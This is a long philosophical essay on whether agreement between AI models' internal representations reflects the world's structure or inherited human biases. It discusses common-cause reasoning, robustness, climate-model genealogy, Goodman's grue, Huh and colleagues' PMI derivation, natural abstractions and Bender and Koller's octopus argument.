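We can multiply the evidence from many weak tests only if the tests are independent of each other once we know which explanation is true. The 204 comparisons between pairs of models discussed earlier don't meet this condition. They reused the same models and the same 1,024 pictures, so a bias that affected one comparison would probably affect the rest. If each comparison favoured world structure by a factor of 1.06, multiplying would give a factor above 4 after 26 comparisons and about 60,000 after all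 204, which is plainly wrong.

### Agreement between witnesses

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, in *The Direction of Time* (1956), gave a general rule for reasoning from correlations. If two events occur together more often than chance allows, and neither causes the other, they probably have a common cause. When all the lights in a house go out at once, a power cut is a better explanation than several bulbs failing together. Once we know whether the power failed, news about one light tells us nothing more about another. For events A and B with a common cause C, this means:

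Pr(A and B | C) = Pr(A | C) × Pr(B | C)

The same equation must hold when C is absent. Reichenbach described such a cause as screening off the two events from each other.

Under Reichenbach's rule, agreement between models calls for a common cause, but the rule does not identify that cause. A nearby cause can also hide a more distant one. If two language models learn from the same collection of recipes and travel writing, they will agree about fruit whether or not the writers were right. We could train a third model on the same collection and perhaps learn more about the training method, but we would learn almost nothing more about fruit.

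Philosophers call a result robust if several different methods produce it. William Wimsatt, whom Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen credit with a key role in the philosophical debate about robustness, calculated how much independence between methods reduces the chance of error. If *n* methods fail independently, and each has a probability *p* of misleading us, the probability that they all do is *p*ⁿ. For five methods that each fail 20% of the time, this is 0.00032, or about one in 3,000.

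Shared data can remove this advantage. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the data contain a fault that misleads every model, and that each model also has independent faults of its own, which bring its total error rate to 20%. All five models will then be wrong together about 10% of the time, and so would a hundred models.

Full independence may be too much to ask, however. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), argues that some of the best evidence in the history of science lacked it. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains of the plant *Clarkia pulchella* jiggling in water. He suspected that their unusual size and shape caused the motion, but the pollen of other plants moved the same way. Another possible cause was a vital force in living matter, but when Brown tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, they moved too. Later experimenters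 varied the liquid, the container and the lighting. By 1913 the physicist Jean Perrin could conclude that the motion came from within the liquid, as Einstein's molecular theory implied.

Many of these experiments were nearly identical and could have failed for the same reasons, so by Wimsatt's standard their agreement was weak evidence. But on Schupbach's account, each was valuable because it eliminated an explanation that the earlier ones had not ruled out. A new experiment does this if the favoured hypothesis would explain a positive result well and the rival would explain a negative result well. In the illustrative calculation, the test with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 comes much closer to meeting this condition than the one with 0.95 and 0.90.

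Schupbach also notes that two explanations can compete without contradicting each other. If either is enough to explain a result, accepting one removes the reason to accept the other. World structure and inherited bias compete in this way. Both could be partly true, but if one fully explains a case of agreement between models, that case is no evidence for the other.

By this standard, the existing comparisons between models provide evidence against some explanations. Agreement between networks with different designs counts against explanations that rely on one design. Agreement between image models trained with and without labels shows that labels cannot be the only source of the similarity. Agreement between a model that has seen only pixels and one that has seen only text rules out training on paired images and captions as the cause. This resembles Brown's move from one kind of pollen to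 many. But in the picture-caption tests, every model had learned from material people had made or chosen, so the tests had no equivalent of Brown's powdered minerals.

#### Climate models as a precedent

Climate scientists have argued for years about how much agreement means when the models are related. Their computer simulations of the atmosphere and oceans often give similar projections. Pirtle et al. (2010) pointed out that the significance of this depends on how independent the models are, which their builders had not assessed. Schupbach reports that the group did a rough survey of six leading climate journals and found 118 articles since 1990 whose authors drew confidence from agreement between models.

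In *When Climate Models Agree*, Wendy Parker (2011) considered several arguments for trusting a hypothesis about future climate because current models agree on it. None of them showed that the hypothesis was likely to be true, or that scientists should be much more confident in it. She called these findings "disappointing". Corey Dethier, another philosopher of science, describes this as the apparent consensus in the literature, at least for hypotheses about the future. He attributes the problem to relying on agreement rather than to the models, which he expects to be more informative when scientists use them in other ways.

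*Climate model genealogy* (Masson and Knutti, 2011) grouped climate model simulations by their patterns of temperature or rainfall, and the groups largely matched the models' known relationships. Models from the same institution were very similar, as were models that used versions of the same atmospheric component. *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) found that a newer generation matched observations better than the older ones, but that most models were closely tied to their predecessors and some shared code and ideas with other models. Climate models can therefore improve without being independent, and we might expect the same of AI models.

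Kuma et al. (2023), in *Climate Model Code Genealogy*, identified 12 main families of climate models. Eos, a science news magazine, reports that their family tree contains 167 models. Weighting every model equally favours code that many models share, so the group proposed weighting them by family. This partly reconciled two generations of models that had disagreed about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

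Language models also come in families, and the picture-caption comparison by Huh and colleagues includes three. One of them, OpenLLaMA, is an open reproduction of another, LLaMA. It has the same architecture, and its first version was trained on a public reconstruction of LLaMA's training data, so the comparison is closer to two families than three. Even unrelated developers draw on many of the same web pages, encyclopaedia articles and books. Weighting models by the origin of their data would therefore give a much smaller count, and people would still have produced the data for every family in the comparison.

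Anyone who argues from agreement to accuracy has to defend both the models' independence and the reliability of their data and training. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, replies to Schupbach that a fact about the world cannot, on its own, explain why several models produce the same result. A person's weight explains the number on a bathroom scale only if the scale works. Likewise, the similarity of oranges and lemons explains why models group them together only if the data and training process reliably capture such similarities.

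Harris goes further and argues that Schupbach's account cannot apply where the models make incompatible assumptions about the system they represent, as climate models often do. This objection has less force for neural networks, because they contain few built-in assumptions about fruit and in this respect are more like measuring instruments than simulations. But a network trained on human records also depends on their quality.

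### Human categories that track the world

People's categories may themselves reflect the world's structure. If they do, human influence, treated so far as a possible source of error, can pass that structure on to models as well as distort it.

The invented word "grue" shows what a category without this connection would be like. In Ramidi and Scharp's version of a puzzle by Nelson Goodman, something is grue if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald that anyone has seen is both green and grue. Yet we expect emeralds first dug up in 2051 to be green, whereas "all emeralds are grue" implies that they will be blue. Whether "grue" seems more artificial than "green" depends on which words we start with, because someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Ramidi and Scharp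 conclude that many of our own words could be grue-like in relation to whatever is fundamental.

W. V. Quine drew a more hopeful lesson in his essay *Natural Kinds* (1969). We learn from experience by expecting similar things to behave similarly, so we must begin with some innate sense of what is similar. Quine used natural selection to explain why this sense works well. Animals that grouped poisonous berries with nourishing ones tended to die young, while those whose groupings led to good predictions left more descendants. On this view, our sense of similarity carries information about the world because the world helped to shape it. Quine thought the fit was imperfect. Colour, for example, matters greatly to human perception but little in physics, and he held that science gradually replaces our innate groupings with better ones.

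In *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991), Richard Boyd described many natural kinds as clusters of properties that some mechanism keeps together. For example, the members of a species resemble one another because they interbreed, descend from common ancestors and develop in similar ways. No single property is essential, so a three-legged dog is still a dog. We can predict what a new member will be like because the mechanism has probably given it most of the usual properties. Boyd also held that the right categories depend partly on the purposes of the people using them, so a category can reflect both human interests and real causes.

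Citrus fruit fits this account well. People grouped oranges with lemons by taste, smell and appearance long before anyone could examine their genes. Geneticists have since found that both descend partly from the mandarin and the pomelo. If a language model learned the grouping only from cooks and gardeners, it inherited a human category and, with it, accurate information about descent.

The category "weed" covers plants that grow where people do not want them. It groups bindweed with nettles, although bindweed is more closely related to the sweet potato. Weeds still share some traits, such as quick growth on disturbed soil, so the category, like most human categories, is less arbitrary than "grue".

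Defenders of the inherited-bias explanation therefore have to show that a pattern depends on something about people that does not itself track the world. Showing that the pattern reached the models through people is not enough, because nearly everything in the models' data did. The world-structure explanation can be right even if the models relied on human categories, as long as those categories are accurate.

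#### Usefulness and truth

Quine's argument assumes that natural selection favours accurate perception. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman denies this. In *The Interface Theory of Perception* (2015), Hoffman, Manish Singh and Chetan Prakash compare perception to a computer desktop. A blue, rectangular icon helps us use a file, but the file is neither blue nor rectangular. They argue that evolution likewise gave us perceptions that guide useful action while hiding what the world is really like.

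Their argument relies on evolutionary games, in which simulated animals with different ways of perceiving compete for resources. In a simplified version, a territory holds between 0 and 100 units of water, with every amount equally likely. Fifty units are ideal, and an animal's payoff is 50 minus the distance from that ideal. Each animal can perceive only two categories. One kind of animal perceives amounts and sees "less" below 50 and "more" above it. Both categories have an average payoff of 25, so its perception doesn't help it choose a territory. Another kind sees "good" between 25 and 75 and "bad" elsewhere, with average payoffs of 37.5 and 12.5. It does better, even though it cannot tell too little water from too much.

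Justin Mark, Brian Marion and Hoffman ran such games in *Natural Selection and Veridical Perceptions* (2010), and the animals that perceived accurately often died out. Prakash and colleagues later proved a general version in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021). As the number of perceptions an animal can have grows, the probability that perceiving payoffs beats perceiving the truth approaches 1. If this describes human evolution, agreement between AI models may show only that they have learned the same human way of perceiving, which evolved to track payoffs rather than the truth.

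Critics reply that the games are too simple. Manolo Martínez, in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019), argues that the result depends on animals whose needs never change. In the water example, suppose the ideal amount is 25 units on some days and 75 on others, and the animals know which day it is. The animal that sees "less" and "more" can choose the half it needs and receives 37.5 on average. The animal that sees the middle range as "good" receives 25. Accurate perception does better because it is useful for more than one purpose. Marlene Berke and colleagues (2022) found the same tendency in evolutionary simulations, where animals with a fixed perceptual system evolved more accurate perception as the number of goals grew.

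The general proof has a similar weakness. It counts all possible payoff functions, including ones in which 50 units of water are ideal and 49 are fatal. In nature, similar amounts usually have similar effects, so an animal that tracks payoffs will also track much of the world's structure. Hoffman's argument still shows that selection for usefulness cannot guarantee accuracy, especially where perception serves a single, fixed need.

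The critics' results concern evolved perception, but the same reasoning plausibly extends to categories that people learn from one another. People use the difference between citrus and other fruit to cook, graft trees, store food and prevent scurvy, and a grouping that misrepresented the fruit would have failed in at least one of these tasks. The category "weed" only has to help people clear ground, so it can be useful even if the plants it groups have little else in common.

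## The argument that models agree because they share a world

To defend the world-structure explanation, Huh and colleagues first give three reasons to expect models to become more alike as they grow. They then describe a simplified world in which models trained on any kind of data end up with the same kernel, which they derive from how often events in that world occur together. The derivation doesn't involve people, but its assumptions show where human influence could enter.

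### Three pressures towards agreement

A model that only has to separate fruit from vehicles can arrange its representations of fruit in almost any way. If it must also predict which fruits taste sour, need a warm climate or keep for months, far fewer arrangements will work. The multitask scaling hypothesis is that fewer representations can handle many tasks than can handle a few. Huh and colleagues apply the same reasoning to data, because each training example adds a constraint. They also regard predicting the next word as many tasks in one.

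According to the capacity hypothesis, larger networks are more likely to arrive at the same representation, even if their designs differ. Suppose one representation is the best possible for a given training objective. Two small networks may be unable to express it and may settle on different approximations. Larger networks can express more functions, so they are more likely to reach the best one.

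Deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data, even when nobody penalises complexity. Huh and colleagues propose that this tendency grows with size. Under this simplicity bias hypothesis, large networks mostly don't settle on needlessly complicated solutions, though they have room for these too, and two networks that give the same answers mostly do so in similar ways.

These pressures give reasons to expect agreement, but they do not determine what the models will agree on. The best and simplest solution for a training set may reproduce whatever biases the set contains. To address this, Huh and colleagues argue that as the data grow, a model that fits its training set also fits the wider population the set was drawn from, which they identify with reality. But a collection of photographs is drawn from the photographs people take. If people rarely photograph empty car parks, a billion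 more photographs will help a model predict photographs without teaching it how common empty car parks are.

Ramidi and Scharp object that the three pressures explain only why agreement might increase, not why models agree at all. The objection is a little harsh, since anything that narrows the range of workable solutions also makes some agreement likely.

Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that AI researchers often try to build systems that reason and perform as people do, which could push models towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They exempt systems built for one narrow purpose from their argument, because these may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

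### From shared events to a shared kernel

The derivation starts with a world that consists of a sequence of separate events, z₁, z₂ and so on, which follow an unknown probability distribution P(Z). A model receives only observations of these events, such as pictures or words, and a fixed function turns each event into an observation. Huh and colleagues assume that this function is one-to-one for every kind of data. For pictures, this means that every event has exactly one picture and every picture belongs to exactly one event.

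Two observations co-occur if their events fall within a chosen window of time. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often this happens with how often it would happen by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Here P(a, b) is the share of co-occurring pairs that consist of *a* and *b*. If oranges and lemons each make up 10% of observations, they would make up 1% of the pairs by chance. If their actual share is 4%, their PMI is the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. A PMI of zero means two things occur together as often as expected by chance, and a negative PMI means they do so less often.

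The next step concerns contrastive learning. The learner receives pairs of observations, some from within the same window and others combined at random, and has to tell which are which. An orange and a lemon are four times as common among the real pairs as among the random ones. If the learner sees equal numbers of both kinds, its best estimate is therefore odds of 4 to 1 that such a pair is real. It expresses the logarithm of these odds as the inner product of the two vectors, so a perfect learner satisfies

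⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = PMI(a, b) + c

where *c* is a constant that depends on the mix of real and random pairs. The learner's measure of similarity has become PMI.

Under the one-to-one assumption, every event has exactly one picture and one word, so two pictures co-occur as often as the events behind them, and so do the two corresponding words. The events, pictures and words therefore all have the same PMI table. A vision model and a language model that both learn perfectly must then have the same kernel, apart from a constant, even though neither was trained on the other's data.

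This result needs further conditions, because not every table of numbers can be a table of inner products. Huh and colleagues prove that a PMI table can be one, after adding a constant, if no two different events co-occur more often than chance. Oranges and lemons would break that condition because they do appear together more often than chance. They call the condition "somewhat strict" but expect it can be relaxed, because models can converge without matching the table exactly. The derivation also covers only contrastive learners, while most models in the picture-caption experiment learned in other ways, such as by predicting the next word. Huh and colleagues cite work suggesting that predictive learners also pick up co-occurrence, but they check the PMI result on real data only for colour.

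Even in the idealised world, the shared kernel records only how pairs of events occur together, so it can miss relationships among three or more. Suppose a lamp lights up when exactly one of two switches is on, and each switch is on half the time, independently of the other. Whatever the position of either switch alone, the lamp is lit half the time. The PMI of every pair is therefore zero, and the kernel doesn't show how the switches control the lamp.

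The kernel also depends on the window. For example, breakfast and dinner almost never occur in the same minute but usually occur on the same day. The derivation gives one kernel for each window and no reason to treat any one window as correct. It therefore does not support the view that "there is only one true map" of the world, which SE Gyges infers from the agreement between models.

Researchers have measured much less agreement than predicted. If two kernels differ only by a constant, centred kernel alignment (CKA) should be 1, and every item should have the same nearest neighbours in both. But Gröger and colleagues found that image and text models share some neighbours but not the distances to them. Real models must therefore be far from perfect learners, or real data must violate the assumptions, and probably both are true.

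### Longer captions

The one-to-one assumption is the easiest to doubt, since a short caption fits many pictures. Huh and colleagues note that language may not be able to convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and that no obvious picture conveys a belief in freedom of speech. They suggest a weaker hypothesis for such cases, that two models agree as far as the information shared by their inputs and the capacity of each model allow.

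They ran what they call a preliminary test of this idea, using captions of different lengths. The photographs and their descriptions came from the Densely Captioned Images dataset. A language model, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, shortened the descriptions, with instructions to keep as much of the important visual information as possible. Alignment rose with caption length, as the weaker hypothesis predicts.

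More words bring a caption closer to a one-to-one match with its picture, but they also reflect more human choices. Caption writers named the objects they noticed, and photographers had often composed the pictures around the same objects. Longer captions could therefore improve alignment under either explanation. The result does count against a crude version of inherited bias, in which models agree only because a picture and its caption have the same main subject. If that were so, further detail should add little, because a short caption would already name that subject.

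### What a human filter does to the theorem

In the derivation, every event produces a picture and a sentence. In practice, people record some events and ignore others. Let r(a, b) be the probability that people record events *a* and *b* together when they co-occur. The models learn only from the recorded pairs, whose PMI is:

PMI in the record = PMI(a, b) + log r(a, b) − log r(a) − log r(b) + log R

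Here r(a) is the average recording rate for pairs that include *a*, r(b) is the same for *b*, and *R* is the average over all pairs. The formula follows from the definition of PMI if we multiply the probability of each pair by its recording rate and then rescale the results so they add up to 1. The log r(a, b) term matters most because it can change the relation between two particular things.

In a hypothetical world where half of all objects are fruit, half are tools, and they appear together at random, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of every pair would be zero. Suppose, though, that people there find mixed scenes untidy and record them half as often as scenes with only fruit or only tools.

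| Pair | Share in the world | Recorded | Share in the record | PMI in the world | PMI in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit with fruit | 25% | always | 33.3% | 0 | +0.29 |
| Tool with tool | 25% | always | 33.3% | 0 | +0.29 |
| Fruit with tool | 50% | half the time | 33.3% | 0 | −0.41 |

Fruit still makes up half of the objects in the record, so we would expect 25% of pairs to be two fruits by chance. The actual share is a third, which is 4/3 of the expected share, and the logarithm of 4/3 is 0.29. Mixed pairs also make up a third, but we would expect half by chance, so the ratio is 2/3 and its logarithm is −0.41.

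A contrastive learner can fit this record exactly by placing every fruit at 0.59 on a line and every tool at −0.59. Without the filter, training would not separate fruits from tools. If photographers and writers both avoid scenes that mix fruits and tools, an image model and a text model will form the same two clusters, even though the world has no such division.

The theorem still holds in this example if we apply it to the recorded events. Both models recover the process that generated their data, and that process now includes people's choices. On the modest reading that Landau and Keren describe, the hypothesis claims only that models recover this process. The two clusters fit that reading but contradict the stronger one, in which the models recover the structure of the world.

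Huh and colleagues come close to conceding the point when they discuss social bias. They predict an accurate model only if the training data measure the world with enough variety and little loss. They also expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more faithfully, rather than remove them. In the example, better models would reproduce the false division more exactly.

However, many filters do less damage. If people record tools less often, whatever else is in the scene, the PMI of independent objects stays at zero. A filter creates false clusters here only if it depends on which objects appear together. Strong associations also survive mild filters. To hide the link between two rare things that occur together four times as often as chance would predict, people would have to record that pair at about a quarter of the usual rate.

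For image and text models to agree, their data must also pass through similar filters. If photographers avoided mixed scenes and writers did not, the image model would have two clusters and the text model none. Photographers tend to choose visible, attractive subjects, while writers can choose anything they think worth mentioning. Where their habits differ, a pattern in both pictures and text is less likely to come from habit alone. Agreement between the models is some evidence for world structure, but its strength depends on how independently photographers and writers chose their subjects.

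### Dragons and grue

Ramidi and Scharp challenge an earlier step in the derivation, the assumption that pictures and texts are observations. Much writing describes things that never happened, and AI-generated images are now widespread on social media. Their clearest example is dragons, which words and pictures place similarly relative to other things, even though no dragon caused any of the data. They conclude that the derivation cannot even describe this case.

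Huh and colleagues allow an "event" to be any variable that links observations, even one with no further physical meaning, so a picture of a dragon and the word "dragon" can belong to the same event. This keeps the mathematics valid for fictional things, but it weakens the conclusion, because the distribution of such events may then describe the storytellers and painters who supply the link.

Another possible reply is that models can represent dragons by their resemblance to real animals such as snakes and bats, because artists gave dragons scales, claws and wings. That is probably right, but people still chose the combination and repeated it in both words and pictures. Dragons therefore show that human practice can make image and text models agree about something that does not exist, but not how much of the agreement about dogs comes from human practice, because real dogs limit what an accurate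 photograph or description can contain. If the world contributes much to the agreement, models should agree more closely about real animals than about mythical ones that appear equally often in the data.

Measurement also adds human conventions. Ramidi and Scharp point out that a rise from 5°C to 10°C doubles the Celsius reading, but the same rise in Fahrenheit is from 41 to 50 degrees. The statement that it is "twice as hot" appears to describe the weather, but its truth depends on the scale.

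The derivation also makes Goodman's puzzle about "grue" more precise. The invented word "grue" applies to green things first observed before 2050 and to blue things not observed by then. Every green thing observed so far is also grue, so both properties have co-occurred equally often with emeralds, grass and everything else. Their rows in the PMI table are identical, and no amount of data from before 2050 can distinguish them. Only a preference for simplicity could do so, and what counts as simple depends on the terms we start with. If networks share a simplicity bias, they may agree on "green" whether or not green is the more natural property.

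One answer is that a vision model starts with pixel values, not words, and a green object in the same light produces similar values on any date. To detect grue, the model would also need the date when someone first observed the object. "Green" is therefore simpler for any system that works from light alone, whatever language its builders speak. This means grue isn't a practical problem, but it doesn't show that green is a fundamental category, because a system with different sensors might find another grouping just as simple.

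### A result about relations

The derivation concerns only relations between items, such as how often oranges occur with other things, and not what an orange is. *Reality and Practice* replaces Plato's cave with a reading based on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. On this reading, members of a category may have only overlapping similarities, as members of a family do, and people group them because the grouping is useful. Pictures and words fit together because people use both in the same activities, within limits that the physical world sets.

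On this reading, the shared arrangement reflects practices at one point in time, and those practices continue to change. Huh and colleagues instead assume a single distribution of events, and this difference suggests a test. If the arrangement reflects practice, models trained on material from different decades should arrange objects differently where customs have changed, even if the objects have not.

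Knowledge of relations alone might still be knowledge of the world. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) relates neural representations to structural realism, the view that science discovers structures that exist in nature. Bertrand Russell introduced the idea, arguing that science reveals only the structural properties of reality. John Worrall later used it to explain how science can progress even though scientists often give up a theory's account of what the world contains. The theory's mathematical structure can survive the change. A structural realist can therefore accept that models learn only relations and still hold that those relations are real.

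The mathematician Max Newman raised an objection to Russell's view in 1928. If we claim only that the world contains some relation with the same pattern as a model's kernel, we learn almost nothing about the world beyond how many things it contains. For example, we could match five coins one-to-one with five animals and call two coins "linked" if the model places their animals close together. The coins would then have the right pattern, although they have nothing to do with animals. The same could be done with any collection that has enough members.

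The PMI derivation avoids this objection because it defines the relation as how often two events occur within the same window. The five coins might not occur together in that way, so the claim could be false. For real training data, however, the relation is co-occurrence in what people recorded. To reach a conclusion about the world, Huh and colleagues must also argue that the human filter has not changed the pattern much.

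### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion from a different argument. He defines an abstraction as a short summary of a system that keeps the information relevant to predicting things elsewhere. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is usually all we need to predict what the rest of the machine will do. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that much of the physical world can be summarized this way, that everyday human concepts largely correspond to these summaries, and that many different kinds of learning system will find the same ones.

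He and his collaborator David Lorell have tried to make this exact with the concept of a natural latent. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its data but does not observe directly. It is natural, relative to a chosen set of parts of a system, if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once we know the latent, the parts tell us nothing more about each other. Reichenbach required the same of a common cause that screens off its effects.
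- **Redundancy:** any one part is enough to work out the latent.

If we flip a coin with an unknown bias in two batches of 10,000, we can work out the bias almost exactly from either batch, which gives redundancy. Once we know the bias, we can learn nothing more about one batch from the results of the other, which gives mediation. The bias is therefore very nearly a natural latent of the two batches.

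Two natural latents of the same parts must contain the same information. Suppose one learner uses a latent L, another uses M, and both latents meet the two conditions exactly. Redundancy means we can work out M from either part. If M could still vary once we knew L, both parts would reflect that variation, and we could still learn about one part from the other. Mediation rules this out, so L must determine M. The same argument with L and M swapped shows that M determines L. The two learners can therefore translate between their latents, however different their internal designs.

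This argument does not require contrastive learning or one-to-one observation, so in those respects it is more general than the argument from PMI. But it applies only where a natural latent exists, and how often one does is an empirical question.

It is also just as vulnerable to the human filter. If people in the fruit and tools example never record mixed scenes, either object in a recorded pair reveals whether the pair is fruit or tools. Once we know that, knowing one object doesn't help us predict the other. The kind of scene is therefore a perfect natural latent of the record. In the world, where fruit and tools mix at random, no informative variable meets both conditions. Two learners could therefore converge on an abstraction that is natural for their data but absent from the world.

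#### Dependence on scale

Critics object that abstractions are natural only for observers of a certain size with certain interests. Temperature summarizes a gas well for someone who handles it by the litre, but not for someone who follows single molecules. Even the entropy of a gas, in the standard statistical account, depends on how finely a physicist divides its possible states. Physics may consist of theories that each work at their own scale and do not fit together neatly.

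Nearly all the data used to train image and text models describe things on the scale of metres, seconds and kilograms. A model trained on galaxies or folding proteins might need categories with no counterpart in photographs. Adding such data would broaden the collection, but people would still have designed the instruments and chosen what to measure.

The objection works against the idea of a single representation for every purpose, but much less well against the world-structure explanation, which does not need one. Patterns that exist only at one scale can still be independent of human habits. For example, a litre of gas has a temperature whether or not anyone measures it, and any creature that handled gas by the litre would benefit from keeping track of its temperature.

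#### Convergent abstractions

The convergent abstraction hypothesis, proposed in 2026, accepts that learning systems arrive at similar abstractions but attributes this to the similar pressures they face. It compares this to convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have similar bodies because each had to swim fast without wasting energy, although their ancestors were very different. The similarity also depended on the backbone they already shared, since squid hunt in the same water without one and look very different from sharks.

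On this view, the more of their situation two learners share, the more they agree. Any learner in our universe might arrive at arithmetic and the idea of objects that persist over time. Learners of roughly human size might also have categories for containers, paths and obstacles. Only learners that study human life or human data would be likely to have "chair", "money" and "promise". The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts much of the same agreement among current models, so this agreement is only weak evidence for one view over the other.

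The two explanations differ over what should happen when the learner or its task changes, and image classifiers provide some evidence. Ordinary classifiers agree with people about most photographs of apples, but a change that people barely notice can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster, so the agreement covers only ordinary pictures.

In *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan (2024) found that when classifiers processed each image at several resolutions at once, the changes needed to mislead them looked much more meaningful to people. For example, to turn a cloud into a mountain, an attack added a dark outline and reused the white of the cloud as snow. This suggests that human-like categories depend on how a network processes images as well as on the images themselves.

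The comparison with evolution still allows that models agree because they share a world. Sharks and dolphins have similar body shapes because water resists their movement in the same way. A biologist who had never seen the sea could therefore learn something about water from their shape, but much less from their backbones, which they inherited from a common ancestor.

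## The argument that training data already links form and meaning

Language models have an obvious common inheritance, because people wrote most of their training data in order to tell each other something. SE Gyges accepts that training data "directly links form and meaning", and that models will sometimes repeat arbitrary human opinions. Form is the observable signal, such as a string of letters, and meaning is what people use the signal to convey or refer to. The concession leads to an argument in four steps:

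1. People write to convey something, usually about things outside language.
2. Their choice of words therefore depends on those things, and also on how people notice, group and name them.
3. A model that learns to predict text has to learn the regularities in people's choice of words, so it absorbs both influences.
4. A text model can therefore agree with other models trained on human data without having discovered the structure of the world independently.

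The arrangement that models share may still be accurate, but people did part of the arranging before anyone trained a model. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence that each one derived the arrangement independently.

Gyges's observation that text is "created, not recorded" is a good reason to accept the first premise. Most pixels in a photograph interest no one, whereas writers put down what they want to communicate. They also decide what is worth communicating, which supports the second premise. The third is more controversial, because an influential argument holds that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

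### The octopus

That argument comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, where NLU stands for natural language understanding. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between forms and what speakers want to achieve with them:

M ⊆ E × I

Here *E* is the set of expressions, *I* is the set of communicative intents, and *M* contains every pair (*e*, *i*) in which a speaker can use *e* to convey *i*. Understanding an expression means working out *i* from *e*. Listeners do this using the expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same across contexts. When a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the name conventionally refers to the French emperor, and the listener has to work out that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside the coat.

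Intents and conventional meanings both involve things outside language. A model that learns only to predict strings receives only expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn the intents or meanings paired with them, however much text it processes.

They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

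The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion. The octopus does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it has noticed that they appear in contexts similar to those of "mango" and "nail". B often answered messages about mangoes and nails with "Cool idea, great job!", so the octopus sends that, and A may well accept it. Finally, a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has no useful answer, because it cannot connect the words with real objects.

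Language models have since become much better at this kind of request. Gyges cites a model that gave a coherent answer when asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. Bender and Koller accepted that a system might give many convincing replies without understanding them, but they expected it to fail eventually because people keep thinking of new things to say. Good answers to new questions count against that prediction, but they do not settle whether the model understands its answers in Bender and Koller's sense.

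Even if Bender and Koller are right about understanding, a text model's representations could still align with an image model's. Bender and Koller accept that neural networks capture similarities in meaning, and they call this a weak reflection of meaning itself. Similarities are enough for two kernels to match. The octopus could place "coconut" near "mango" without knowing what either word refers to, and a vision model might place the two fruits near each other too.

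### Training data that goes beyond form

Bender and Koller limit their claim to models that learn only from form. They accept that a model could learn some meaning from data that pairs form with something else, and much real training data does.

Captions are the clearest case, because each one pairs a sentence with a picture. The model receives the same picture that the writer described, which is a little like the joint attention that Bender and Koller consider essential to learning a language. In research they cite, toddlers learned a new word from someone attending to the same object, but not from a speaker behind a screen. Class labels also pair language with pictures, but each label only names a category.

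Ratings of chatbot answers provide a different link between form and meaning. Developers use them to train chatbots to give replies people prefer, so the ratings carry information about what people wanted when they asked. Some philosophers have argued that only models trained on such feedback can refer to things. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects that this has absurd results. If a model were already so good that the feedback left it unchanged, the models before and after training would be identical, yet only the second would refer to anything. Ratings also cannot explain the picture-caption results of Huh and colleagues, because the language models in their main comparison had learned only to predict text.

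Program code is a less obvious case, because the link is inside the text. Programmers often publish unit tests with their code. A test might check that a function returns 4 for the inputs 2 and 2, which pairs the function with an example of its behaviour. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn from such pairs, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret tests. That condition seems too strict. Programmers usually write tests they expect to pass, so a model could predict the tests better if it learned what the code does.

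### What a model can learn from assertions

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues studied how much a learner could in principle learn from such tests in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021). They define an assertion as a statement that two expressions have the same value in a given context. In Python, a programmer might set x to 3 and then assert that x equals 3. Ordinary language has similar assertions, such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns". Both kinds of assertion are informative only because people tend to assert things they believe to be true.

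The group generously let their imaginary learner choose any two expressions and any context, ask whether the expressions are equal there, and always receive the right answer. It succeeds if it needs only a finite number of questions to represent each expression in a way that shows which expressions are equal in every context.

The learner can succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it is valid, as in simple arithmetic. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and stops at the first one that equals the expression. That string's position in the list becomes the expression's representation, so "2+2" and "1+3" get the same number. The search always ends because it eventually reaches the expression itself.

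The method can fail if an expression's value depends on its context. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages, each with its own hidden value M, which is either a whole number or infinity. Programs in these languages check whether a number *n* is less than M. If M is infinite, the answer is always "true". But after any finite number of questions, M could still be a finite number larger than every *n* the learner has tried, so the learner cannot know whether the check always gives the same answer as the word "True".

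This limit applies to perfect emulation, and Merrill and colleagues make no strong claims about natural language. A text model needs far less than perfect emulation to share some neighbours with an image model. Even the successful learner's representation captures only that "2+2" and "1+3" have the same value, not that this value is the number four. A model can learn from assertions how expressions are related, but in human text those assertions are only as reliable as the people who make them.

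### Words used together

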